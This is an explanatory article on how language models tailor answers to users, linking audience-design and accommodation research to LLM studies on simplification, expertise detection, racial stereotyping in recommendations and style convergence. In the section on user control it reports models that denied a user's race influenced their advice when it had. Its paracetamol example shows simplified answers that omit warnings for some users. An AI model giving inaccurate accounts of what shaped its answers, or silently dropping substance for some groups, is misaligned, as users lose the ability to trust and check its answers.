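# How Language Models Adapt to Different Users, and When That Becomes Unequal Treatment

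## How people adapt their speech to listeners

People change how they speak to suit whoever is listening. A doctor describes a diagnosis in different words to a colleague than to a patient, and most adults talk differently to a toddler than to a judge. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, are trained on huge quantities of text to produce more text, and they also vary their answers depending on the user. A model may change its wording, its level of detail, or the facts and advice it gives when it treats the user as a novice, an expert, a second-language speaker or a member of some social group. Linguists and social psychologists have studied how people adapt their speech since the 1960s, and their work supplies many of the terms and some of the warnings for studying the same behavior in models.

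Suppose an adult with a cold asks how much paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) is safe to take. A medical leaflet might read: "Adults: 500 mg to 1 g every four to six hours; maximum 4 g in 24 hours. Do not take concurrently with other paracetamol-containing products, including many cold and flu preparations, owing to the risk of liver damage." A pharmacist talking to a friend might say: "One or two of the 500 mg tablets every four to six hours is fine, but don't go over eight in 24 hours. And check your cold remedy, because loads of them have paracetamol in already and doubling up can damage your liver."

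For someone who finds English hard to read, the pharmacist might write: "Take one or two 500 mg tablets. Wait at least four hours before you take more. Do not take more than eight tablets in 24 hours. Many cold medicines also have paracetamol in them. Do not take both. Too much can hurt your liver." Or the pharmacist might end the note after the eight-tablet limit, leaving out the warnings about cold medicines and liver damage.

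The friend's answer differs from the leaflet in register, the variety of language suited to a situation, such as formal, technical or chatty. The note in short sentences is a simplification, which makes a text easier through shorter sentences, more common words or less detail. It drops the upper end of the dosing interval, which leaves the reader no worse off. The note that stops early changes the substance of the answer, meaning its facts, warnings, options and recommendations as opposed to its wording. It looks like further simplification and is the easiest version to read, but it omits the warning about cold medicines, and the person asking has a cold.

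Simplifying a text often means leaving things out, and whether an omission matters depends on the reader, so it is not always easy to tell simplification from a loss of substance. The shortest note would be enough for a hospital pharmacist, who already knows about the cold medicines, but a reader who did not know about them could not tell from the note that anything was missing.

### Audience design

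Sociolinguists have long observed that the same person speaks differently on different occasions. William Labov argued that this depends on attention, and that people speak more formally the more closely they monitor their own speech. In *Language style as audience design* (1984), the linguist Allan Bell argued that speakers respond mainly to other people, and that attention is at most a mechanism through which listeners affect speech. He called his theory audience design.

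Bell drew part of his case from re-examining an experiment that Labov's side had relied on. The psychologist George Mahl had played white noise through headphones so that speakers could not hear themselves, and had also turned them away from the interviewer. Bell looked at how often one of these speakers used the standard "th" in words like "thing". Without noise, the rate fell from 96 to 72 percent when the man could no longer see the interviewer; with noise, it fell from 86 to 77 percent. Noise lowered the rate when he could see the interviewer and raised it when he could not. The evidence is thin because it comes from a single speaker, and for the "th" in words like "them", noise mattered more than turning away. But it shows that losing sight of a listener can change speech even when the speaker's ability to hear himself stays the same.

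Bell sorted listeners by whether the speaker knows they are present, accepts them as part of the conversation, and speaks to them directly. The addressee meets all three conditions. An auditor is part of the conversation but is not being addressed at that moment. An overhearer is someone the speaker knows is within earshot but who is not part of the conversation. An eavesdropper is present without the speaker's knowledge and so cannot affect the speaker's style. Bell predicted that a listener's influence on style decreases from addressee to auditor to overhearer to eavesdropper. Recordings of a Hawaiian creole speaker known as "Sailor" fit the prediction. On three features of grammar, he moved towards standard English by an average of 62 percent when an outside researcher interviewed him, and by 29 percent when the same researcher merely joined a group of his friends. Bell had no such measurements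 for overhearers, only conflicting anecdotes. At an inn in Oberwart, Austria, a group of bilinguals switched from Hungarian to German when people at a nearby table asked them to. In a bar in East Sutherland, Scotland, Gaelic speakers refused a similar request to switch to English.

The best-known evidence for audience design comes from New Zealand radio. Two stations shared a building and a pool of newsreaders, so the same person might read the same news on both in a single day. Station YA had a higher-status audience than station ZB. Bell measured how often four newsreaders voiced the "t" between vowels, which makes "writer" sound like "rider", and each did so markedly more on ZB. Topic, studio and task stayed the same, so Bell concluded that the audience accounted for the shift. The newsreaders could not hear their listeners and were adapting to an idea of them. On YA, they moved towards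 the prestige accent of British broadcasting, which their audience admired but did not speak.

Nikolas Coupland studied face-to-face speech at a travel agency in Cardiff, where he recorded an assistant talking to clients from a wide range of occupations. Her pronunciation indicated a client's social class almost as well as the client's own did. Clients' voicing of the same "t" sound ranged from zero among professionals to 80 percent among unskilled workers. The assistant's ranged from 12 percent with the class just below the professionals to 67 percent with unskilled workers. Bell calculated from Coupland's figures that, with the three classes below her own, the assistant moved on average about 55 percent of the way from her usual level to the client's. With the two classes above her, the shifts were small, and half of them were away from the client's level. Bell attributed her flexibility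 to her job, since a salesperson has good reason to win clients over.

Adjusting to a particular listener takes time, and Bell thought that in short encounters staff fall back on a "house style" aimed at the customer they expect. Labov had asked salespeople a question in three New York department stores of different status and noted whether they pronounced the "r" after a vowel. Their speech varied twice as much with the store as with their own age or race. Labov was the customer every time, so the staff cannot have been adapting to him individually. Bell interpreted their speech as a response to each store's typical customer.

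Speakers can also adapt their speech to people who are absent, which Bell called referee design. One boy in Reading, England, who had just returned to school after months of truancy, used far more nonstandard forms with his teacher than he did otherwise, apparently to side with friends who were not in the room. British pop singers who put on American accents do something similar, but with a group they do not belong to.

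Coupland later criticised the theory at length. He thought that ruling out other causes of the newsreaders' shift does not establish that the audience caused it, and that the theory gives too much weight to listeners and too little to speakers. In *The Guidebook to Sociolinguistics*, Bell accepted some of these criticisms and reworded parts of the model, but kept its central claim that people design their style primarily for and in response to an audience.

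### Why people converge, and how listeners take it

Audience design describes how people adapt their speech better than it explains why. The social psychologist Howard Giles and his colleagues had been studying the motives since the early 1970s, in work that became communication accommodation theory. Accommodation means adjusting one's language to the person one is addressing. *Communication Accommodation Theory* (Giles and Ogay, 2007) describes its two main forms, convergence and divergence. Speakers converge when they make their behaviour more like the other person's, in accent, speed, pauses, length of turn or even smiling, and diverge when they accentuate the difference. They can converge on some features while diverging on others, as French Canadian shoppers in Montreal did when they used fluent English to ask for a French-speaking assistant.

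People converge to win approval, since people tend to like those who resemble them. Convergence also makes conversation easier to follow and speakers less anxious. But people who converge may lose some of their sense of identity, or their standing with friends who overhear. Divergence protects group identity. Giles, Coupland and Coupland, in *Communication, context, and consequence*, describe a study in which people taking Welsh lessons answered recorded questions from a man with a very English accent. When he asked why they were learning what he called a dying language with a dismal future, they broadened their Welsh accents, and some used Welsh words in their replies. One woman was silent for a while and then conjugated an obscene Welsh verb into the microphone.

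Listeners generally respond well to convergence. In one experiment, both slow and fast talkers felt closer to a man who spoke at their own pace, and were more willing to volunteer when he asked for help. But listeners also judge why a speaker is converging. According to Giles and Ogay, they consider the speaker's ability to adapt, the effort it took, and any outside pressure to do it. A professor who uses student slang may strike students as condescending. Matching a listener's language doesn't guarantee a friendly intention either. At the time of one study in Catalonia, convention reserved Catalan for conversations between Catalans, so a Castilian speaker who tried to speak it often got a reply in Castilian and took this as a rebuff, even though the reply was in their own language.

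### Adapting to a stereotype

To adjust to a listener, a speaker must form a view of what the listener is like, and that view can be wrong. Giles and colleagues report experiments in which people shifted their speech towards how they believed their partner spoke, regardless of how the partner actually sounded. Pairs who began by sounding alike diverged when one thought the other had higher status. The lower-status speaker became faster and more standard, while the higher-status speaker became slower and less standard, and each believed they were moving closer to the other's speech. In Thailand, Leslie Beebe had children of Chinese descent talk with two interviewers, both native speakers of standard Thai, one of whom was ethnically Chinese. The children responded to that interviewer's appearance by using more Chinese-influenced vowels, although the interviewer used none.

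Accommodation theorists call it overaccommodation when a speaker adjusts more than the listener needs or wants, often because of a stereotype. A common example is foreigner talk, the slow, simplified speech that people use with someone they take for a non-native speaker. It helps some listeners but can insult those who do not need it. Speakers can also overaccommodate in their choice of language. Giles and Ogay cite research in Japan on foreigners who speak excellent Japanese but are still answered in English. The Japanese speaker may want to keep a boundary between insiders and outsiders, or may simply want a chance to use English after years of study.

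There is more research on how people speak to older adults. Younger adults tend to speak to them slowly, with basic grammar and exaggerated politeness, and about very simple topics, regardless of the individual's abilities. At its most extreme, this becomes a kind of baby talk. Choosing simpler topics changes the content of the conversation as well as its manner. People with physical disabilities report similar treatment, including people asking their companions questions about them, such as "Does he take cream in his coffee?"

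Linnda Caporael and her colleagues found that some nurses used baby talk with groups of residents in institutions, regardless of what the residents could do for themselves. Residents who managed independently found it demeaning and irritating, while others with much lower abilities found it comforting. The nurses' mistake was failing to find out whom they were talking to, rather than using baby talk at all. Telling people to stop does not reliably work. Giles and colleagues note that researchers observed overaccommodation to older people even where the training of home-care assistants strictly ruled it out. Giles and Ogay also argue that the harm can accumulate, because older people who meet condescension everywhere may come to accept the view of themselves that it implies. They link this to worse health, but they offer that last step as a theory of how ageing goes wrong, and there is much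 less direct evidence for it than for the talk itself.

### Common ground

Most of the findings so far concern the form of speech. The New Zealand newsreaders read the same news on both stations, and voicing a "t" did not change the facts they reported. But experts and novices often need different content, and the psychologists Clark and Murphy explain why in *Audience design in meaning and reference* (1982). They use "audience design" more broadly than Bell does, to mean the way speakers fit what they say to the knowledge and beliefs they share with particular listeners (their "common ground").

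People cannot directly observe what others know, so they estimate common ground from a few kinds of evidence. One is community membership. Two Parisians or two cardiologists can assume they share the knowledge common to their group. Another is shared experience, such as a film they both watched. A third is the conversation itself, since both people can draw on anything either has mentioned. A speaker might begin with "the woman who sold me a bottle of Chanel No. 5 this morning" and later say only "the perfume lady". Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) describe how common ground grows as two people talk, with the speaker able to build on each point they accept as understood. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in communication*, likewise hold that people have to update their common ground moment by moment.

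Listeners assume that the speaker had good reason to think they could work out what was meant. Clark and Murphy call this the design assumption. An experimenter tested it by handing Stanford students a photograph of President Ronald Reagan standing beside his budget director, David Stockman. People in a separate survey had expected everyone to recognise Reagan but not Stockman. When asked "You know who this man is, don't you?", students named Reagan and never considered that the question might be about Stockman. When the question was "Do you have any idea at all who this man is?", 18 of 20 took it to be about Stockman. The students worked out which man was meant from what the questioner seemed to expect them to know.

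Listeners apply the same reasoning to how much a speaker says. Someone who says "sit in the desk chair" implies that there is another chair to avoid, because otherwise "the chair" would have been enough. An expert who gets an answer meant for a novice has to get through points that both parties could have taken for granted, and may wonder why the speaker made them. A novice who gets an answer meant for an expert misses steps that the speaker left out as common knowledge. On vocabulary, physicians, nurses and patients in a study cited by Giles and Ogay all thought it more appropriate for professionals to move towards everyday language than to keep to medical jargon.

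Deciding what to leave out is harder than choosing vocabulary, because listeners who assume that an answer was made for them will also read meaning into its omissions. The adult with a cold who receives the shortest note about paracetamol has some reason to conclude that no other medicine in the cupboard is a problem, since a helpful pharmacist would have mentioned it. A missing warning can therefore mislead more than an obviously incomplete one, especially when the listener trusts the speaker.

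### Where the comparison with chatbots weakens

A chatbot also needs information about its users to adapt to them. Users may state facts about themselves, such as a job or an illness. Their spelling, vocabulary and grammar may suggest their education, region or first language, even if they never mention it. Some products store details from earlier conversations and add them to later ones, and the software around a model may give it account details such as a name or location. In Clark and Murphy's terms, a chatbot has some evidence of community membership and a good record of the conversation. In a typed exchange, however, it gets almost none of the information people get from being in the same room, such as a frown that would prompt a pharmacist to start again. How models represent users internally, and when those representations change an answer, are separate empirical questions.

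The human theories' account of motive fits chatbots less well. People converge to win approval and diverge to protect an identity, but a model has no known social motive of either kind. When researchers measure convergence in models, it may come from training on text in which people accommodate one another, or from later training that favours replies people rate highly. Similar output is not evidence of a similar cause, so models may not stop converging under the same conditions as people.

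The two also differ in scale. If the Cardiff assistant had misjudged her working-class clients, the harm would have been limited to one agency, and her colleagues could have overheard her doing it. One model talks to millions of people, mostly in private, and has the same tendencies in every conversation. A bias too slight for any single user to notice can become a consistent difference in what whole groups of people learn about their medicines, and users don't see the answers other people receive.

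## Three views of how far a model should adapt

Chatbot users differ in what they know and how easily they read, and people disagree about how much a model should adapt its answers to those differences. Supporters of full adaptation think a model should work out what a user needs and shape the whole answer around it. Supporters of fixed substance accept changes in wording and tone but want the facts, warnings and recommendations to stay the same for everyone. Supporters of user control want users to decide how much a model adapts, or at least to know when it has adjusted an answer to them.

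Asked the paracetamol question, a fully adaptive model might give a hospital pharmacist only the dose and give someone with little English the dose and the warnings in short sentences. Under fixed substance, both would get the warning about cold medicines. Under user control, both might see a short answer with a button for more detail. Few people defend any of these views in pure form, and most of the relevant studies give some support to more than one.

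### Full adaptation

The case for full adaptation is that an accurate answer is useless to a user who cannot understand it. Asking users to specify the level they want puts the work on those least able to do it, since beginners often do not know how much detail they could ask for. Human speakers also adjust to their listeners without being told to.

There is also evidence that some groups find the same language harder to process. Knoeferle, Möller and colleagues (2025), in *How desirable is alignment between LLMs and linguistically diverse human users?*, review experiments in which older adults had more trouble than younger ones working out the meaning of an unfamiliar word from its context. In another experiment, people looked at pictures while they heard a sentence about the sun going behind something. Native English speakers and Japanese speakers of English both looked towards the picture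 of a cloud in anticipation, but the Japanese speakers were slower. Knoeferle and colleagues think models that adjust to such users could save them effort. However, the cloud experiment tested listening, and someone reading a chatbot's answer can slow down or go back.

A few years ago, models adapted badly even when the prompt named the reader. Rooein, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Know Your Audience*, put 100 science questions to four models, including ChatGPT and GPT-3, and asked for answers suited to particular ages, school grades and levels of difficulty. They scored the answers with the Flesch-Kincaid reading ease formula:

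206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Higher scores mean easier text. An answer for an 11-year-old should score between 90 and 100, and one for a college graduate below 30. ChatGPT averaged 17.3 when the prompt named an 11-year-old and 17.5 when it named someone of 22 or 23. GPT-3 wrote easier text for younger readers, scoring 42 for the youngest and 33 for the oldest, but 42 is still college-level text. Across the four models, only about 15 percent of answers fell in the recommended range.

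The formula measures only the length of words and sentences, so it misses a good deal. Rooein and colleagues trained a separate program to sort the answers by intended reader, and it distinguished answers for children from answers for adults almost perfectly, so the models were changing something the formula did not detect. The formula also cannot detect omissions, and it would score the paracetamol note that leaves out the liver warning slightly better than the complete one.

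More recent results are better. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries*, Im and Färber (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite expert summaries of computational linguistics papers for non-specialists. They showed both versions, in random order, to readers from other scientific and technical fields. The readers found the rewritten version easier to understand in 73 of 92 comparisons, and simpler in 70. They were less sure that it sounded more natural, seeing no difference in 42 comparisons and favouring the original in 14. Im and Färber ran no significance tests, and they asked readers which version seemed easier but did not test what they had understood.

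Im and Färber's model wrote one simplified version for all readers. In *ExPerT*, Park, Tark and Gong (2026) tried to match each answer to what the user knew about that particular question. They recruited 40 students of chemistry, computer science or business and gave each a task in each of the three subjects, so everyone spent some time outside their own field. Before each answer, students rated their expertise on the question from novice to expert. A version of GPT-4o then wrote two answers, one with instructions to match its detail, terminology and difficulty to that rating. Over 1,270 questions, average satisfaction was 3.71 out of 5 for the ordinary answers and 4.36 for the matched ones.

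Those answers relied on what students reported about themselves, but ExPerT can also estimate expertise without asking. It gives a model the question's text and a record of how the user typed each word, including how long they held each key, the gaps between keys and the number of backspaces. It also includes ten other questions from the same user, with their own ratings. The estimates were off by an average of 0.40 points on the five-point scale, compared with 1.16 for the best earlier method that Park and colleagues tested. The keystrokes contributed little to this improvement, since the question text alone gave an average error of 0.49.

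Keystroke records did help in some cases. One self-described expert typed "Tell me everything that you know about priority scheduling and multilevel queue scheduling". The model classed this user as a novice from the text alone, because asking for "everything" looked like asking for an overview. When it also had the keystroke record, which showed fluent typing of the technical terms, it classed the user as an expert.

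Sixteen of the students later returned to rate new answers to their old questions. Unadjusted answers averaged 3.59, answers based on the student's self-rating 4.01, and answers based on ExPerT's estimate 3.98. The last two did not differ significantly, so for these students ExPerT's estimates worked about as well as self-ratings. Ratings of the answers rose more among beginners and experts than among students in the middle of the scale.

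The main difficulty is that users can be satisfied with an answer without knowing what it left out. ExPerT adjusts the level of detail as well as the vocabulary, so its answers for novices may contain different facts from its answers for experts, and a novice would struggle to notice. Errors in the estimates can also affect some users more than others. Park and colleagues acknowledge that tiredness, an unfamiliar keyboard or a motor impairment can affect typing, and a system that treats slow typing as a sign of ignorance would repeat the mistake of the nurses who used baby talk with every resident. The estimates were also less accurate when the ten examples came from other people, and a chatbot would have only such examples for a new user.

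### Fixed substance

Supporters of fixed substance can point out that users can usually tell when an answer's wording is too technical or too childish and ask the model to reword it, but they cannot ask for a missing warning if they never knew about it.

Simplification can also unintentionally change a claim. One of the summaries in Im and Färber's study described a dictionary of English syntax as "not suitable to use in generation directly". GPT-4o-mini changed this to "not easy" to use for creating new sentences, which makes the dictionary sound inconvenient rather than unsuitable. Another summary described the notion of a correct translation as "not intuitively clear", meaning that researchers had to choose a definition. The simplified version called the idea "not easy to understand", which wrongly implies that the difficulty lay with the reader.

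Im and Färber had computer scientists edit 47 of the summaries to restore technical terms and the strength of the claims. The edited versions scored 41 for reading ease, compared with 49 for the model's versions. No one from the intended audience rated the edited versions, so it is unclear how much the extra precision reduced understanding. Im and Färber recommend treating a model's simplifications as drafts for an expert to check, but people who ask a chatbot a question rarely have an expert available.

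OpenAI publishes rules for its models in a document called the Model Spec, whose current version dates from 29 October 2026. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German report on the update, OpenAI removed most of its detailed style rules so that style could follow users' preferences more closely. One of the document's five core values is honesty, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model "knows, does and is uncertain about".

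Combining flexible style with strict honesty resembles fixed substance but requires less, because a model can be truthful without giving everyone the same facts. The shortest paracetamol note, for example, leaves out facts even though every sentence in it is true. Other parts of the Spec fit the other two views better. A new subsection, "consider context carefully", covers how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people want, which is close to full adaptation. Another core value is strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves, which supporters of user control would welcome.

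OpenAI also openly treats one group differently. Its *Model Release Notes* describe principles for users aged 13 to 17 that the company added to the Spec in December 2025. Models should refuse these users some kinds of roleplay and, when there are credible signs of risk, encourage them to involve a parent or another trusted adult. This changes the substance of answers because of who is asking, but the rule is public, so anyone can criticise it. OpenAI argues in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that "public clarity about model behavior matters for both fairness and safety".

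Published rules are only a partial guide to what users get. KIberblick quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the new version of the Spec with the old one line by line and finds them similar in philosophy and practice. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. Deciding what a short answer can safely leave out is often such a case.

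That decision is also the main problem for fixed substance, because the level of detail belongs to both form and substance. If every user must receive every fact that any user might need, the pharmacist has to read the whole leaflet and the person who struggles with English may give up halfway. One compromise is a factual floor, a set of relevant facts that every user must receive while tone and wording can vary. Researchers have tested this experimentally. Someone still has to choose the facts, and the right choice depends partly on the user.

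A default answer can suit some people better than others, so giving everyone the same answer is not neutral either. *Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024) tested seven chat models with about 120,000 generated requests for advice on choosing an American university or a neighbourhood in New York, Los Angeles or Chicago. Some requests gave no hint of the user's race. Others stated it ("keep in mind, I am Black"), mentioned something associated with a racial group, or used features of a dialect. The researchers then looked up the racial make-up of each recommended place in government statistics.

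When a request gave no hint of race, the recommendations were closest to those for White users. In both cases, the neighbourhoods GPT-4o suggested were on average 39 percent White. Users of other races had to reveal more to get results that reflected their background. The researchers measured who lives in a neighbourhood, not whether it would suit the user, so they cannot show that White users got better advice. But their results suggest that an answer can reflect assumptions about the user even when the request contains no personal details.

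### User control

Kantharuban and colleagues argue that users should know when a model has inferred their identity, and should control whether it affects the answer. A person who writes "keep in mind, I am Black" probably wants the model to consider their race. A student who mentions volunteering for an organisation that mainly serves Black communities may not want this, and may not be Black. In both situations, the models shifted their recommendations towards places with more residents or students of the user's race. The shift was largest when users stated their race, and smaller but still consistent when they only mentioned something associated with it. Dialect alone had little or no effect.

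Users who stated their race did not always get useful personalisation either, and could get a stereotype of their background instead. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B drew on so few places that its suggestions for Black users covered neighbourhoods with only 7.8 percent of the three cities' Black residents, compared with over 50 percent for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The researchers also asked each model whether the user's race had influenced its recommendations. The neighbourhoods GPT-4o suggested to Black users were on average 36 percent Black when it answered yes and 16 percent when it answered no, compared with 12.5 percent when the request gave no hint of race. So the denials were wrong on average, although race shifted the recommendations far less in those cases. When users had only implied their race, the models answered yes at most 7.7 percent of the time.

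Kantharuban and colleagues describe this as obfuscation, but the result does not require any intent to hide. A chatbot's reply to such a question is also generated text, and the model may have no reliable information about what shaped its earlier answer. This makes disclosure harder, because users cannot find out whether a model has adapted an answer to them just by asking it.

Another approach is to let users set the level themselves. In *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, Panigrahi and August (2026) had 16 people use two chatbots for 15 minutes each to explore topics they knew little about. One was an ordinary chatbot, and the other had a slider with five levels of complexity. Most of the participants were academics with scientific backgrounds. Thirteen valued the slider's flexibility, and 13 found the ordinary chatbot inconsistent in how much information or jargon it gave them.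 Seven typed the level they wanted into their questions, including four who had not yet seen the slider. That counts against the claim that beginners cannot say what they need, though people with academic training are probably better at it than most.

A slider is useful only if moving it changes the model's answers in the right way. Panigrahi and August asked models to answer 98 scientific questions at five levels, from college student to senior researcher. They measured jargon as the share of words missing from a list of 3,000 familiar ones, and also counted facts and characters. Answers nearly always got longer as the level rose, but jargon and the number of facts often fell. The best model on jargon, a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, raised it at every step for 46 percent of the questions, but raised all three measures at every step for only 17 percent. When the levels were further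 apart, from a child to an expert, it raised jargon at every step for 80 percent.

The test is strict, so these results are better than they look. Five different values in random order would rise at every step only once in 120 times, so 46 percent is far above chance. The same model raised jargon for 99 percent of questions between the first two levels and about 77 percent between the last two. The models could distinguish a college student from a doctoral student but had more trouble distinguishing a postdoctoral researcher from a senior one. Participants noticed something similar with the slider, and 10 of the 16 wanted more distinct levels.

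The slider also creates a conflict between user control and fixed substance, because 13 of the 16 participants wanted less information as well as less jargon when they turned the complexity down. Supporters of user control can reply that adults are entitled to a short answer, but supporters of fixed substance can object that nobody can meaningfully choose to give up a warning they have never heard of. A slider could partly meet that objection by showing what the shorter version omits.

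Knoeferle and colleagues also suggest giving users a choice, in their case over how closely a model matches their language. The same person might want a strict language teacher on one occasion and an easy conversation partner on another. Another reason to ask individuals, according to their review, is that group membership predicts behaviour poorly. In one study of a spoken computer system, some older users chatted to it as if it were a person, while others gave it short commands. Knoeferle and colleagues also worry that people who talk to models a great deal may come to write like them, and lose some of the variety that comes from age, gender or speaking several languages.

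ChatGPT users can already pick a base style and tone, and adjust characteristics such as warmth and the use of emoji. These settings cover the manner of an answer, which users can judge for themselves. The main weakness of user control is that it helps only people who know there is something to control. Many users never open a settings menu, so most people get the default, and someone still has to choose whether that default should adapt to each user or stay the same for everyone.

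### Where the views part

Much of this disagreement depends on how models behave, and it is unclear whether they adapt too much. Full adaptation is attractive if a model adjusts about as far as a considerate person would, but much less so if it copies users more closely than people copy one another or responds to a stereotype. It is also unclear whether users welcome adaptation. The students in ExPerT preferred answers that matched their expertise, but that is little evidence of whether someone who writes in a regional dialect wants a chatbot to reply in it.

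Supporters of fixed substance accept changes in wording, so their case depends on whether, and how much, facts, warnings and advice also change with the user. A study with many thousands of requests can detect differences too small to affect one person's decision. The 3-point shift in the neighbourhoods GPT-4o suggested when it denied considering race might make no difference to where someone lives, but the 23-point shift when it acknowledged race could easily do so.

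It also matters whether anyone can detect that a model answers users differently. Asking the model may not reveal this, because its account of what influenced an answer can be wrong. Researchers can send the same question under different identities and compare the answers, but users who don't suspect a difference have little reason to try. If developers can't detect the difference either, nobody can offer users a choice about it.

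A model may be justified in leaving the liver warning out of an answer about paracetamol for a hospital pharmacist, even though the difference is large and visible. Leaving out the same warning because a user's English is poor is much harder to justify.

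## Do models match a user's style more than people do?

Researchers have mostly counted words to compare how closely models and people copy the person they are talking to. Older ChatGPT models followed their users' wording more closely than people follow each other's. It is less clear how much of this was matching style rather than staying on topic, and whether newer models do the same.

### Measuring convergence

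The simplest measure compares how much of something two messages contain:

style matching = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

Here a is a quantity measured in a message, and b is the same quantity measured in the reply. If articles make up 6 percent of the words in the message and 4 percent of those in the reply, the score is 1 − 2/10, or .80. Equal rates give a score of 1. Researchers often apply the formula to function words, the small grammatical words such as "the", "of", "not" and "we", because people choose these words with little thought and the topic affects them less than it affects nouns.

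Two people who have always written alike will score highly without either of them adapting, so the score needs something to compare it with, such as a reply taken at random from another conversation. It also cannot show who moved towards whom. A second measure keeps the two directions apart:

convergence = P(reply has feature | user's turn has it) − P(reply has feature)

The first term is the share of replies that contain a feature when the user's message contains it. The second is the share of all replies that contain it. Suppose a model answers 100 messages, 40 of which include a negation such as "not". If 50 of its 100 replies include a negation, including 28 of the replies to those 40 messages, its score is 28/40 − 50/100, or .20. A negative score means that the feature is less common in replies to messages that contain it than in replies overall.

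This formula measures how strongly replies depend on the user's message, not how similar the two are. A model that put "not" in every reply would score zero for that word, because the message would make no difference. A feature that appears in 95 percent of replies cannot score above .05. Long replies contain most of the common function words whatever the user writes, so low scores for these words are normal.

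### Models that take over a conversation

Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, had sixteen models take over one speaker's lines from the sixth turn on in written conversations between two people. The conversations came from English-learning material, film scripts and radio interviews. The researchers compared each line a model wrote with the line it replaced and with a random line from the same collection. The models were versions of Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

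The models often matched the previous line more closely than the original speakers did, but not on every feature. Sixteen models and three collections gave 48 comparisons for each feature. The models matched the line's length significantly more closely in 30 of the 48, reused more of its words in 38, and repeated more of its proper nouns in 17. For individual classes of function words, the figure ranged from 5 to 27.

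Half of the sixteen models had been trained only to predict text. The others had also gone through instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests as an assistant would. The tuned versions generally converged less, though they repeated more proper nouns. Blevins and her colleagues suggest that a model trained only on prediction learns to continue a document in the same style, while instruction tuning encourages it to add something new.

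Some of the apparent copying comes from how the score works. In one dialogue, a customer says "I will take ten", and the original speaker replies by asking whether to add "some baby's breath". The largest Llama model, before tuning, instead asked whether the customer wanted them delivered. On quantifiers (words such as "some" and "many"), the model's line counts as the closer match because neither it nor the customer's line contains one. Only about 27 percent of the human lines contained a quantifier, so a model that seldom uses them will match most lines without adapting to them.

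Length causes a similar problem. Eberstadt (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, reanalysed the models' lines in the English-learning dialogues by counting the grammatical patterns they shared with the previous line. Every tuned model shared more patterns than the original speaker had. But the tuned models' lines also contained more patterns in total, so they shared more even with unrelated lines. Once Eberstadt held the number of patterns constant, the tuned models' odds of reusing a pattern were about 40 percent lower than those of the untuned models. Five of the eight tuned models still reused somewhat more patterns than people did, and the other three did not differ detectably from people.

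A user may notice the total overlap, whatever its cause, but the corrected figure is better evidence of whether the model is responding to that particular user.

### Real conversations with ChatGPT

None of those dialogues was spontaneous, and the people in them were not talking to a chatbot. In *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, Blevins (2026) then studied real conversations from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share. She took up to 5,000 conversations in each of eight languages and applied the second formula in both directions. For comparison, she used everyday English dialogues and an online chat channel where people helped each other with the Ubuntu operating system.

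The English scores were:

| Who is replying | Function words | Negations only | Nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT to a user | .068 | .213 | .442 |
| A user to ChatGPT | .035 | .081 | .141 |
| People in everyday dialogues | .036 | −.005 | .132 |
| People asking for Ubuntu help | .022 | .012 | .104 |
| People giving Ubuntu help | .020 | .011 | .103 |

ChatGPT matched users' function words about twice as closely as users matched ChatGPT's, though both scores are small. The difference was much larger for nouns. On average, ChatGPT was 44 percentage points more likely than usual to use a noun when the user had just used it. For users, the figure was 14 points, close to what people score with each other.

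ChatGPT converged more than its users in all eight languages, which included Russian, Turkish and Chinese. Its function-word scores were roughly two to three times the users' scores, and its noun scores were three to four times as high. The comparisons between people were only in English, so these results don't show whether ChatGPT converged more than two speakers of the other languages would.

Users matched ChatGPT's style much as they would another person's, except that they converged more on negations. Blevins thinks this may be a response to the model's own strong convergence on negations. When a model follows a user's "not" with one of its own, it may be agreeing or confirming that something doesn't work, and the formula cannot distinguish either from style matching.

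### Answering the question or copying the user

Noun scores are the most striking result and the hardest to interpret. Someone who asks about a contract will get an answer containing the word "contract", and few of ChatGPT's other replies will contain it, so the score will be high even if the model has not adapted its style. Blevins tried to limit this by counting only common nouns that have at least one synonym in a dictionary database (in the six languages where the database allowed it). But the listed synonym is often not a realistic substitute. A lawyer asked about a contract, for example, would not switch to "agreement" just to avoid repetition.

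The Ubuntu channel offers a partial check on whether topic alone can explain .442. It seems that it cannot, because people answering technical questions there also have to stay on the subject, and they scored only .103. But the ChatGPT conversations contained about ten times as much text as the Ubuntu ones, with the same average number of turns, and a reply of several paragraphs has many more chances to repeat the user's nouns than a single line of chat. Subtracting the general rate barely corrects for this, since most nouns are rare outside their own topic. Eberstadt found that all sixteen models in the earlier study were also closer to the previous line in vocabulary and meaning than people were, and warned that this kind of similarity "conflates accommodation with topical echoing".

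Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, found a way to distinguish adaptation to a partner from similarity that comes from doing the same task. They had pairs of GPT-5 agents play a game in which one player describes an abstract shape and the other picks it out from 20. They then built artificial pairs by combining descriptions of the same shape from two different games. Members of an artificial pair had the same task but had never interacted, so any wording they shared could not come from adapting to each other.

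About 98 percent of GPT-5's turns contained wording that both players used, in real and artificial pairs alike. In recordings of people playing the game, about one turn in five contained shared wording in real pairs, and hardly any did in artificial pairs. People invented short names such as "the batman" and kept using them, and by late in the game they used only about 30 percent as many content words as at the start. GPT-5 kept using full descriptions such as "lime-green three-pronged crown". Its turns averaged about 59 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 7 for people, which made some overlap almost inevitable.

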